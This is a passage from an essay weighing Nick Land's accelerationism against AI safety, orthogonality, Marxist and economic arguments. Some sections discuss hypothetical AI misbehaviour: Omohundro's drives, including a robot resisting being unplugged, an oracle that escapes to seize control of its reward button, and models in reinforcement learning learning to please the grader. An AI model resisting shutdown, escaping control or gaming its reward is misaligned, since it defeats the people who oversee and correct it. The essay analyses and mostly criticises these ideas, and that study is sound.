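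The experiment used multiple-choice questions, and a model that chooses well on a test may still act badly when it has real work to do. Still, the experiment goes further than the Warwick writers did, because it measures how much a story changes the outcome. The results also fit Land's theory poorly, since the most effective stories were about restraint and people had chosen to add them.

### What they reject

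These researchers would agree that competition can take a society somewhere nobody chose, but they reject Land's further claim that nobody can change the direction. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, but only after institutions can function without people. Until then, workers can strike and officials can refuse orders. On Land's account, people have been capital's material since the Renaissance and could never have stopped it.

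Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income, taxing it, requiring human decisions in critical matters and giving people AI representatives that bargain for them. They admit that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, since a country that keeps them gives up wealth to countries that don't, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Land could cite this in his favor, but the lack of a plan in 2025 doesn't show that none is possible. Hendrycks thinks global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that selection depends on. Critch wants to reduce the pressure itself, and observes that it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to persuade one member not to go with the others. He calls finding such points of leverage "changing our fate".

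AI safety researchers entirely reject the claim that there are no good grounds to resist. Hendrycks makes the longest case against it, responding to technologists who would welcome machine successors, such as Google co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning who expects AI to be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". Hendrycks says they confuse evolution with progress, since evolution has also produced lions that kill other males' cubs and arms races that leave both species no better off. He also says that machines locked in such a contest might suffer too, so resisting it could be a kindness to them.

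He also offers an argument for delay to people who care only about filling the universe with intelligence. Because the universe is expanding, waiting puts some galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion are still reachable and that about three are lost each year. Waiting ten years would therefore lose about thirty galaxies, and would be worth it if it lowered the chance of ruining the whole future by as little as two in a billion. Land would deny that a future full of superior intelligence could be a ruined one.

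## Does intelligence choose its own ends? The dispute over orthogonality

Hendrycks's calculation about lost galaxies can persuade only someone who thinks a very capable machine might want something worthless. Land thinks such a machine could not last, and much of his theory depends on this. If every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up wanting more intelligence, nobody can build Alexander's gardener, because it would outgrow the human values its makers gave it. But if minds can keep the goals they start with, what machine intelligence does will depend on who builds it and for what purpose.

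### Any goal, and the means to every goal

In 2012 Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can vary independently, like positions along the two perpendicular axes of a graph. He thought people doubt the thesis partly because the only clever beings they know are social animals, which care about things like loyalty and status, while a machine need not.

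Yudkowsky defends the orthogonality thesis by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paper clip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them, even though nobody cares about paper clips. The skill needed to reach a goal therefore seems separate from caring about it, and a machine might have the same skill and care only about paper clips.

That argument is about what is possible and leaves open what is likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes AI safety writers for defending the claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one, that the intelligence and motives of real machines will be almost unrelated.

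The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that some motives are very likely. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess, in his example, would resist being unplugged, since an unplugged robot wins no games, and it would want more computing power. It would also protect its goal, because if it came to prefer draughts it would win less at chess, which is a loss by its present standard. The idea of instrumental convergence comes from these "basic AI drives".

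Land accepted the drives and used them to argue against Bostrom. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes, Land lists them as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He omits the robot's drive to protect its goal, which is the drive that causes his theory the most trouble.

### Overgrown means

Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final end "except through hypertrophy", or overgrowth, "of an instrumental value". For example, a taste for sweet things led apes to eat ripe fruit and have more young, and their descendants like cake for its own sake.

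This is a plausible account of where ends come from, but it hardly supports the conclusion that only the drives are real. The means that outgrew their original purposes produced birdsong, football and stamp collecting as well as curiosity. Land also points out that people invented contraception, so evolution failed to make them devote themselves to spreading their genes. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue that developers will find it hard to give machines the goals they intend. Both are right that a mind can escape the purpose that shaped it, but most people who use contraception are not trying to become more intelligent.

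Pollack, a conservative blogger, finds Land's account of nature plausible but thinks he cannot know that there is nothing beyond it. If there is a higher purpose, perhaps God's, human values may be more than a trick of evolution. If there isn't, nothing obliges anyone to put intelligence first, and Pollack is free to care about the health and happiness of human societies. This answers Land on what to value, but not his prediction that minds with such values will lose.

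### Who has to be beaten

Land argues that a mind that improves itself will outcompete one tied to an outside goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, makes a more careful case for the same view. It grants that reason alone cannot force a goal on any mind, and that a superintelligence need not be friendly. But it claims that when agents compete and improve themselves in rich environments, goals that run through intelligence have "a systematic Darwinian advantage" over goals that don't.

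Suppose three AIs each start with one data centre, and whatever they put into growth doubles in a year. The first wants only to become more intelligent and reinvests everything. The second wants to cover the world in rose gardens and spends a tenth of what it has on roses every year. The third wants roses just as much but reinvests everything until it is safe to plant them. After ten years the first and third each have 1,024 data centres and the second has 357. The second AI has fallen behind by spending on roses early, but competition has given the first no advantage over the third, because both have done the same things.

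The 2026 post's writer replied to readers that the distinction between means and final ends breaks down in the long run, because the third AI may never feel safe enough to plant a rose, and a goal that an agent always postpones makes no difference to the world. This is a good point as long as strong rivals remain. But if the third AI defeats them, or reaches an agreement they can't break, it will plant its roses and the first AI will not, so the two goals would lead to very different worlds.

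A mind that already controlled everything, the singleton of Bostrom's theory, could also keep an eccentric goal, because it would have no competitors. Land expects rivals to grow inside any such ruler, as cancer does in a body. But elephants have far more cells than people and die of cancer less often, partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or self-destruct. Systems can therefore differ in how well they control internal rivals.

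Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to help it find a rock to settle on, then digests most of that brain once it has settled. Bacteria have survived without brains for more than three billion years. The 2026 post allows for this by specifying rich environments, but then intelligence has an advantage only where its benefits outweigh the resources it uses.

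Readers disagreed about whether the post refuted anybody. One reader could not tell whom it was arguing against, since believers in orthogonality have long discussed how a mind's goals might shift as it learns. The complaint is fair if orthogonality means only that strange goals are possible, but the post disputes the stronger claim that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal would be no harder to build than any other.

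Another reader asked what the writer meant by calling a universe full of paper clips valueless. The writer answered that a valuable universe contains interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. By this standard, a universe full of paper clips might be very valuable if the most intelligent agent were a machine devoted to them.

### Gandhi and the pill

In the post "Will-to-Think", Land argues that people ought to want the self-improving mind, not only expect it. He starts from Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can see that taking the pill would lead to murder. Yudkowsky uses the story to show why a mind might protect its present goals, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

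Land thinks the story avoids the difficulty by letting Gandhi know the result in advance. In his version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values, even radically, in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think. He calls the choice "Boolean" (yes or no) and says it depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer other than no is self-defeating.

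Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money Nakamoto cited in the Bitcoin paper, replied that Gandhi has many other options. He could look for the way of becoming more intelligent that is least likely to overturn his values. He could first work out what it means to preserve a value, or study which methods of thinking lead to sound conclusions. Land would probably answer that a rival who swallowed the pill at once would overtake Gandhi, but that returns to the argument about competition and its limits.

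Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's research institute, thought the pill unrealistic but defended part of Land's point. She argued that if Gandhi followed Wei Dai's suggestion and spent years studying ethics, the studying itself would change his values. Wei Dai replied that it might not, since some people think hard about morality, decide that there are no moral facts, and keep the values they had.

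Another defender of Land in the same discussion compared a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a person, and observed that curiosity increases with intelligence. But the four animals share one evolutionary history, in which curiosity helped them find food and avoid danger. A machine with a different history might be very intelligent but not curious about anything outside its task.

Land also argues that nobody can consistently think their way to refusing the pill, because to consider the matter is already to side with thought. Suppose a surgeon offers a mother an operation that would double her memory but might leave her indifferent to her children. She asks about the risks, thinks it over for a month and declines. She has relied on her intelligence throughout, and she doesn't contradict herself by using it to decide that she doesn't want more of it at that risk. Land's own question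 relies on the same distinction, since someone who trusts intelligence as a guide to the right thing wants the right thing, not intelligence for its own sake.

A weaker form of the will-to-think is much easier to accept. Most people would rather act on values they have examined, and someone who refuses ever to think about his values in case they change is probably making a mistake. Taylor accepts roughly this, and would take the pill. But this weaker form allows a person to examine her values slowly, with other people, and to stop when the method of examination looks likely to damage her judgement.

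### The priestess at Delphi

Land calls a superintelligence that answers to nobody Pythia, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. He ends "Will-to-Think" by arguing that a greater mind would help people get whatever they want, so pursuing any goal leads them to Pythia, and he concludes, "Thus, what we really want, is Pythia."

In his Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen. Böhm-Bawerk's farmer likewise needed a pipe to bring spring water to his door, but his goal was still the water. Negarestani thinks Land changes the meaning of "want" halfway through the argument, from having a goal to needing a means to it. He adds that if everybody had to pass through Pythia, the sensible response would be to demand the right to question her or find a way round.

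A means sometimes does become an end, as money does for misers. If everyone needed Pythia all the time, many people might come to love her, but that would be a fact about their psychology, not something their other wants had implied.

The first half of the argument is doubtful too. More intelligence is useful for many purposes, but people have limited time, and some of their purposes can't be put off. A superior mind that will arrive in ten years can't help a woman who wants to spend this evening with her dying father, and she would lose that evening if she left to help build it.

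### Neither orthogonal nor diagonal

In 2024, Taylor set out a position between Land's and Bostrom's. Land describes his view as a diagonal cutting across the axes of intelligence and goals. Taylor makes this precise as the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend toward a single point as intelligence increases, and rejects it. She also rejects strong orthogonality, Yudkowsky's claim that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. Her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, holds that some of what an agent cares about changes as it thinks, but not toward a single point.

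One of her arguments starts from inconsistent preferences. Suppose Dan prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p to exchange his drink for one he likes better. A friend can offer him cocoa for his tea, then coffee for the cocoa, then tea for the coffee, leaving Dan with his original drink and 30p poorer. If he were cleverer, he would notice and change one of his preferences, so not every set of wants survives an increase in intelligence. But he could become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, each of which gives a different order, and being cleverer would not determine which order he chose.

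Another argument is that learning can make it unclear what a goal refers to. A man who wants to keep the body he was born with may learn that most of its atoms have been replaced many times. He then has to decide whether he cared about the atoms, the shape or the memories, and no fact of physics settles it. Taylor thinks any mind that learns enough will face this problem, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new picture of the world.

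Bostrom could reply that a machine might have beliefs that change and a separate set of goals that don't. Taylor doubts that minds divide so neatly, because a person's behaviour doesn't show how much of it comes from belief and how much from value. One woman thinks rain is 20% likely and minds a soaking eight times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Another thinks rain is 50% likely and minds a soaking twice as much. For each of them, the expected harm of leaving the umbrella at home is double the expected nuisance of taking it (1.6 against 0.8, and 1 against 0.5), so both take it.

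Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, since the two women could differ internally even if they act alike. She relies more on logical induction, a method for estimating the probability that a mathematical statement is true, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. Computer programs bet on statements, the bets pay out when a theorem prover settles them, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from the axioms, so their prices may end up almost anywhere, which resembles a free choice of values. But nobody can generally tell in advance which statements these are, and their prices must still be consistent with the others, so the free part is not separate from the rest.

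These arguments are informal, as Taylor says, and they work better for people than for hypothetical machines. A mind that had made its preferences consistent and learned most of physics might keep its goals fixed from then on, and she does not think anyone has ruled out a stable machine devoted to paper clips. Obliqueness makes Alexander's gardener harder to build, since human values may change before anyone can write them down. It offers Land little support either, because a mind that revises its goals as it learns need not come to value intelligence above all else.

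### The button

In "Pythia Unbound", Land discussed a scenario about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its makers designed it to want people to press a button, which they do when it answers correctly. It gives good answers until everyone trusts it. When someone asks for a cure, it supplies the design for a tiny machine, which spreads and turns the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and guarding it. Land was delighted by the escape, but he urged the oracle to ignore the button and improve itself instead. By Omohundro's reasoning, it would have no motive to ignore the button, and would become more intelligent in order to guard it better.

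Current training has something like the button. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. A model trained this way might come to care about the score itself. If the grader gives long answers higher scores, such a model will write them even when a user would clearly prefer a short one.

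More varied practice tasks would make the habit of working out what the grader wants more likely to spread. If a model makes 1,000 attempts across ten kinds of task, a trick that suits only one kind can help in about 100 of them. Across a hundred kinds, it can help in about ten. Working out what the grader wants can help in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

This argument supports part of what Land and the 2026 post say about selection. Pressure from many different tasks should favour general means over particular ends, and a general means could start to guide what a model does even when it conflicts with what people want. Hendrycks's argument about selfish AIs implies the same. But training rewards satisfying the grader, whose criteria come from outside the model. A model that spent its attempts thinking about how to become more intelligent instead of finishing the tasks would score badly.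 Self-improvement might spread too if developers rewarded models for designing better models, but as another way to satisfy the grader. These models are much more like the oracle with its button than the Pythia that Land hoped would ignore the button.

We can learn little from this kind of selection about reflective minds, which examine their own aims and decide whether to keep them. The training program changes a model from outside, without needing its approval.

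To test the claim about reflection, researchers would need to let several highly capable systems with different aims revise those aims for a long time, with no grader and no competition, and then compare the results. Land's theory implies that the systems would all come to have intelligence as their highest aim. If Taylor is right, their aims would change but not all become the same. Orthogonality in Bostrom's sense requires only that some system could keep the aim it started with, however strange.

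Moral philosophy is the closest people come to choosing their ends by reasoning. Peter Singer concluded that people in rich countries should give away much of their income and that eating meat is usually wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe, at least as able a philosopher, defended the Catholic ban on contraception. They reached very different conclusions after decades of hard thought, which fits Taylor's view better than Land's, although their disagreement is evidence only about human intelligence.

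## Is capital an agent? Philosophical and Marxist objections

Land's theory requires capital to be something like Singer or Anscombe, an agent that pursues its own ends, even if it isn't conscious. Many who deny this learned from Land or share his sources. Nearly all of them agree that capitalism pushes people to do things they would rather not do, but they doubt that anything other than people does the pushing.

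### The missing half

Mark Fisher admired Land. This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013) reprints a passage in which Fisher called Land "our Nietzsche" and enjoyed his attacks on academics who wrote papers about class conflict and then went to the pub. But in his essay "Terminator vs Avatar", which Neon Vagabond excerpts, Fisher argued that Land had kept the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory in which capitalism dissolves old ties and dropped the half in which it rebuilds them.

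Fisher pointed to what had happened in the years since Warwick. Land had expected capital to tear off its human mask. Instead, companies advertised computers with cute pop songs, and people used the computers to follow celebrities' marriages. Fisher thought Land's mistake was fundamental, because capitalism needs familiar things to contain what it sets loose.

Fisher also thought Land had confused capitalism with markets. The French historian Fernand Braudel distinguished ordinary trade, where many sellers compete, from the level above it, where a few big merchants control supply. Fisher followed him in calling capitalism an "anti-market", and gave Microsoft and Wal-Mart as examples. In 1999 an American judge found that Microsoft could have charged $49 for its Windows 98 upgrade, with no sign that it would have lost money. It charged $89 because a company study had found that this price would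 bring in the most revenue, whereas a seller with serious rivals would also have had to consider their prices.

Land answers that monopolies and ministries are brakes on capital, not part of the process they slow. This description fits some cases well. In the seventeenth century, guilds persuaded several German cities to ban the ribbon loom, which let one worker do the work of many, and the ban slowed the machine's spread.

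If the state only slows capital down, though, an economy should grow faster when the state withdraws. In the 1990s the Russian government freed most prices, sold its factories, and largely lost the power to collect taxes or enforce contracts. Output fell by about 40%. By 1998 about half of industrial sales were barter, with factories paying one another in tyres and steel instead of money. Land could fairly put some of the blame on the Soviet planners, who left behind factories that nobody needed. But if he also argued that an economy of gangsters and unpaid debts is not a free market, he would be conceding that a free market needs courts and police.

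Monopoly is also awkward for Land, who would class it as a brake on acceleration. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Profits from search had helped to pay the researchers who in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Monopoly therefore sped up the development of AI, which Land cares about most.

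The state's role in AI may be growing. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In Communis' *The Dead Labour of Thought* (2026), a talk given in London in November, the Marxist philosopher Alberto Toscano asks how an industry that needs so much money, electricity and water, and promises to take most people's jobs, could avoid turning to the state as its "ultimate guarantor". Investors whose data centres will take years to pay for themselves want someone to guarantee the power supply and keep protesters out.

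Tuomas points out that in Deleuze and Guattari, groups of people escape from capital, while in Land capital escapes from people. Fisher wanted to restore Deleuze and Guattari's version, in which capital holds people back. The history of Napster fits that version. In 1999 the program let millions of people copy one another's music without paying. Record companies sued, and Napster shut down in 2001. Two years later Apple was selling songs for 99 cents each. Land could fairly reply that Napster had no way to pay musicians, but the record companies that sued it were themselves capitalist firms.

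### What a traffic jam is made of

Like Land, the historian Moishe Postone thought that capital dominates everyone, including the rich. In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), he criticised Marxists who thought the only problem was that the wrong people owned the factories, because he was more interested in a kind of domination that no person or group controls.

Suppose most weavers take an hour to weave a yard of cloth, and each yard brings them £10 after they have paid for yarn. One weaver gets a power loom and weaves two yards an hour. Leaving aside the cost of the loom, she earns nearly £20 an hour until the others have power looms as well. Competition then cuts the price until a yard brings only £5. The weavers now have to weave two yards an hour to earn the £10 they earned before, and anyone still using a hand loom earns £5 an hour. Postone compared this process, which nobody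 ordered, to a treadmill, and took it to be what Marx meant when he called value an "automatic subject".

On this reading, capital's motion is real and has a direction, but it would stop if people no longer lived by selling their work or their goods in a market that counts the work at the going rate. In *A Marxist heresy?*, Cunningham (2015) quotes Marx's description of capital as "a mere point of transition", a social form with a beginning and an end. He argues that without some idea of what might come after capital, an accelerationist has only speed to celebrate. *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* argues that Land wrongly treats capital and the economy as separate, because the only possible economy is capital's.

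A traffic jam is a pattern that moves by itself, although it consists only of people. In an experiment published in 2008, Japanese physicists asked 22 drivers to go round a 230-metre circle at a steady 30 kilometres an hour. A jam soon formed and crept backwards at about 20 kilometres an hour, although every car was going forwards, and it forced each driver to stop in turn. American researchers later repeated the experiment and found that a computer controlling the speed of a single car could smooth the jam away. Markets are harder to change this way, because a weaver who slows down to help the others loses her customers. Weavers need a rule that binds them all, such as the British act of 1847 that limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day.

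Land has a good reply. A brain is also a relation, between cells, and no single cell wants anything or understands a sentence. If a person can be an agent while consisting of cells that only respond to their neighbours, then consisting of people doesn't rule out capital being an agent.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an agent must have a picture of the world, have goals, and act on both together. A company can pass this test. If its steel division lobbies for tariffs while its car division lobbies against them, the board can notice the conflict and settle it. In the world economy, steel companies and car companies pay for opposing campaigns every year, and nobody settles the conflict on behalf of capital as a whole.

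Capital as a whole does not act to secure its own growth either. Suppose two ferry companies carry 1,000 passengers a day between them at £10 each, and each passenger costs £6 to carry. Together they make £4,000 a day. Then they undercut each other until both charge little more than £6 and make almost nothing. A single agent that wanted capital to grow would have kept the fare at £10. Land might reply that capital aims at better ferries, not profit, but after the price war neither company can afford one. The passengers save nearly £4,000 a day, and most of them will spend it on something other than ferries.

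Postone's side also has a weakness in its promise that people could live otherwise. They did so for most of history, but with far fewer goods. Postone thought the Soviet Union didn't count as a way out, because Soviet workers still lived by wages. This protects his theory much as Land protects his own by counting anything that accelerates as capital. Israel's kibbutzim are a closer test. Their members shared income for decades and paid one another no wages, but they sold their produce on ordinary markets and borrowed from banks. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim began to pay members different salaries. So a village can live without wages for two or three generations, but nobody has shown that a country could do so and stay rich.

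Some recent writers deny that capital needs labour at all. In *Exocapitalism* (2025), Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo call capital "an algorithmic germ" that could live in people, bacteria or silicon. They argue that value comes from standing between two places and profiting from the difference. In *Lifted AF*, a review published in September 2026, Wark enjoys the book's freshness but recognises an old idea in it, the theory of merchant capital. The book explains accumulation through trade, as with Marx's cotton merchant, and leaves out the spinners' labour.

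But such profits disappear as merchants pursue them. Suppose wheat costs £200 a tonne in one port and £230 in another, and shipping costs £10. Merchants buy in the first port, which raises the price there, and sell in the second, which lowers it. Once the gap is £10, the profit is gone until a bad harvest or a change in what people eat widens the gap again. Poliks and Trillo's best example is Salesforce, whose software helps companies keep track of their customers. For years it mostly charged a fee for each employee who used the software, so its income depended on how many people other firms hired. In 2024 it began selling AI customer-service agents at $2 a conversation. A business like this could do without its clients' employees, but it would still need their customers.

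### Speed as something to watch

Benjamin Noys first came across Land's work as a student in the early 1990s and privately called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism". When Land's ideas came back into fashion, Noys looked for a more exact name and chose "accelerationism". He later realised the word was already in Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), which he had read.

Noys meant the name "accelerationism" as a criticism. In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), quoted by e-flux, he described French writings of the 1970s as "an exotic variant" of the policy of making things worse. The reasoning was that if capitalism contains the forces that will destroy it, its enemies should push it further. Noys saw this as part of a wider shift among philosophers toward affirming things rather than refusing them.

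In *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2014) tried to explain why anyone would find accelerationism attractive despite its defeatism. He argued that people must either do exhausting jobs or go without work, and that accelerationists offer to turn this misery into a thrill. He thought this failed as politics but accurately reflected how unbearable much work still is.

Land's essays invite a warehouse worker whose scanner counts the seconds between parcels to see herself as part of a planetary intelligence assembling itself. She might prefer to know who set her target. Since 2022, a Californian law has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that leave no time for breaks. Such a law is possible only because managers choose the quotas. Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* makes a related point about machines, which range from sewing machines in sweatshops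 to terminals for high-speed trading. Picturing them all as one machine hides the difference between the people who own the terminals and the people who do the sewing.

e-flux's *Abysmal Plan* adds that this style is already "the aesthetics of capital". Companies present a friendly face in public, and the Terminator, who never feels pity or stops, is how capital looks in its own daydreams. A reader who thinks he has seen through the friendly face may only have bought the other product.

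In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, the preface to a new edition of his book, Noys (2025) asks why anyone should still criticise a movement that seems nearly dead. He answers that language models have made its subject urgent. He thinks accelerationists were right to challenge the left's fear of technology, but replaced that fear with an equally uncritical love of technology. He compares them with the Italian Futurists, who in 1909 began praising speed, machines and war. Many Futurists volunteered in the First World War, and their leader, Filippo Marinetti, later supported Mussolini. In Noys's view, they turned technology from something people make and own into a mythical force, and people who see it that way stop asking who controls it.

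Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, argues that language of this kind also raises the value of companies. Investors value Palantir, which supplies data software to armies and immigration police, far above what its revenue would justify, and he argues that its chief executive's talk of a struggle for the West helps to support that valuation. Toscano uses "technofascism" for the possibility that a new form of capitalist power is taking shape around such companies and the idea of superintelligence. His case is strong on Palantir, whose software helps governments to track and detain people. It is weaker when he groups Dario Amodei's hope for lasting American dominance with Elon Musk's support for the European far right. He also treats the warnings of catastrophe in Anthropic's share prospectus as part of the hype. American law requires a company selling shares to disclose serious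 risks, so these warnings are weaker evidence of salesmanship than Palantir's posters.

Land's theory could be theatrical and still be true, and he picked the right kind of AI in an essay full of cyberpunk. Noys explains why people enjoy the theory, but they might enjoy a correct theory for the same bad reasons. His objection is stronger against the claim that there are no good grounds to resist, because much of that claim's force comes from the staging, which puts readers in the position of someone who can only watch as a Terminator crosses a ruined city. Noys wants people to take control of technology instead, though he says much less about how they could.

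### A party for the eclipse

Land faces the same dilemma as e/acc, because a victory that is certain needs no campaign. Marxists faced it in 1896, when the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why they had founded a party to bring about an inevitable revolution, when nobody would found one to bring about a lunar eclipse. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that people's efforts are among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse, so a revolution can be certain because people will work for it.

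Land could use the reply, but he would then have to explain why people are certain to do the work. His best explanation is competition. Suppose 50 laboratories each have a 10% chance of building a dangerous machine. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If any one laboratory drops out, that chance hardly changes, so everyone is free and the result is still nearly certain. But the calculation assumes that the laboratories act independently. If an agreement cut each one's chance to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 5%.

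The "unconditional" accelerationists, a group of bloggers active from about 2016, tried to avoid the dilemma by having no programme. They called their position anti-praxis, praxis being the Marxist word for action guided by theory. Vincent Garton, quoted in Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020), says this doesn't mean "Do nothing", an answer he finds tedious. He thinks human action is unimportant compared with the size of the process. He answers the question of what is to be done with "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go".

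In *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (Synthetic Zero, 2017), Edmund Berger argues that societies are becoming too complex for any group to steer. He cites the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. It had four linked units, each with 25 possible settings, and it kept trying new settings until all four units settled down. Four units have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and Ashby's machine settled in a couple of seconds. A hundred units would have about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶.

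The sum depends on every unit affecting every other and all of them having to settle at once. Twenty-five separate groups of four would each settle in seconds, and Ashby himself concluded that brains adapt part by part. Societies often do too. A country can decide which side of the road to drive on without first settling its wages and pensions. Berger also expected rising complexity to favour smaller firms, but Amazon has grown from about 570,000 employees at the end of that year to around one and a half million now.

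Berger also ends up with a programme, which faces the old dilemma. He favours exit and agorism, a libertarian strategy of trading outside the law until the state withers, because they help the process along. One reader replied that if people give up steering, someone else will try to steer without telling them.

Xenogothic reads anti-praxis more modestly, as acting outside official institutions and letting them catch up. Its example is marriage, which has changed enormously without any party planning it. But easier divorce in England also required an act of Parliament, passed in 1969 after years of campaigning. readthis.wtf's *Geist is a Foxfish* rejects both surrender to a dark fate and the fantasy that politics controls everything, and warns against mistaking positive feedback for "a gradual revelation of finality". The warning comes from within accelerationism, and it applies to Land as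 much as to any Marxist who was sure the revolution would come.

Garton's version is the most consistent, because he leaves people free to pursue whatever they think good, including a campaign for a treaty on AI. He can predict that the campaigner will fail and that her efforts will serve ends other than her own, but anti-praxis gives her no reason to stop.

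## What the economic and AI record shows

Garton may be right that a campaign for an AI treaty would fail. That depends on facts about growth, money and governments, and we now have enough of them to test three accelerationist claims: that accumulation feeds itself, that nobody can change its direction, and that it is heading toward machine intelligence.

### Growth before and after the 1960s

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in *Science* that closely fitted estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. Half jokingly, they used it to predict that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.9 billion.

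The economist Michael Kremer explained in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) why such a curve had worked for so long. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a larger population invents more, and those inventions support a still larger population. The growth rate then rises in proportion to the population, as it does in the growth equation when φ is 2. In the estimates Kremer used, the population grew about 0.07% a year from the year 1 to 1650, 0.4% from 1650 to 1900, and 1% from 1900 to 1960.

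He also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the ice sheets melted and the sea rose. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and so the most inventors, was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted a similar record with three successive steps, each with a steady growth rate. World output doubled about every 224,000 years when people hunted, about every 900 years once they farmed, and roughly every 15 years with industry. The first change made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 60 times. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two changes are a weak basis for extrapolation, and much of the early data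 is guesswork. Estimates of the population in the year 1 run from 170 million to 300 million or more, so the figures give little basis for choosing between Kremer's single curve and Hanson's steps.

Since then growth has been much steadier. American output per person has risen by about 2% a year since the 1870s, through electricity, two world wars and the internet. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and now grows by about 3%. Kremer's loop depended on extra output leading people to have more children, some of whom became inventors. When people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors.

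This is awkward for Land, because the loop ran for thousands of years without capitalism and weakened in the countries where capitalism was most advanced. His case is stronger if machines take over research, because output could then be turned into inventors again without depending on people's decisions to have children.

How much this would matter depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Even so, by their estimates, each doubling of chip density requires only about 15% more research to keep up the pace, while each doubling of productivity in the American economy requires more than eight times as much. If machines did the research and their number doubled whenever productivity did, progress in chips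 would speed up, but progress in the economy as a whole would slow down unless somebody paid for many more machines.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, whose estimate of innovators' profits Andreessen relies on, looked for signs of runaway growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021). He mainly asked whether computing can substitute for other goods and services. Suppose computing grows 50% a year and haircuts 1%. If people spend 5% of their money on computing, the economy grows about 3.5%. If they spend half, it grows about 25%. But if cheap computing reduces that share to 1%, growth falls to about 1.5%. He then looked at what else should happen as a singularity approaches.

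| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward computing as it gets cheaper | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No |
| Owners of capital take a rising share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |

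At the pace he measured, even the last two were about a century away from the levels his model associates with a singularity. The list includes wages because, in his model, workers remain necessary and each has ever more machines to work with. Land expects the opposite, so falling wages would not be evidence against his theory.

The two signs Nordhaus did find have since become stronger. In 2025 workers' share of American business income fell to its lowest since records began in 1947. S&P Global expects large American companies to spend $2.06 on new equipment and buildings for every dollar of depreciation, the highest figure since the 1980s, according to *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026) reports that S&P also attributes about half of American private-sector growth over the past year to high technology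 and AI.

Productivity and pay have changed much less. American output per hour rose by a little over 2% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than in the 2010s but slower than around 2000, and pay after inflation rose by about 1% in 2025. Companies are investing as if runaway growth were coming, but it has not yet appeared in the rest of the economy.

### AI that speeds up AI research

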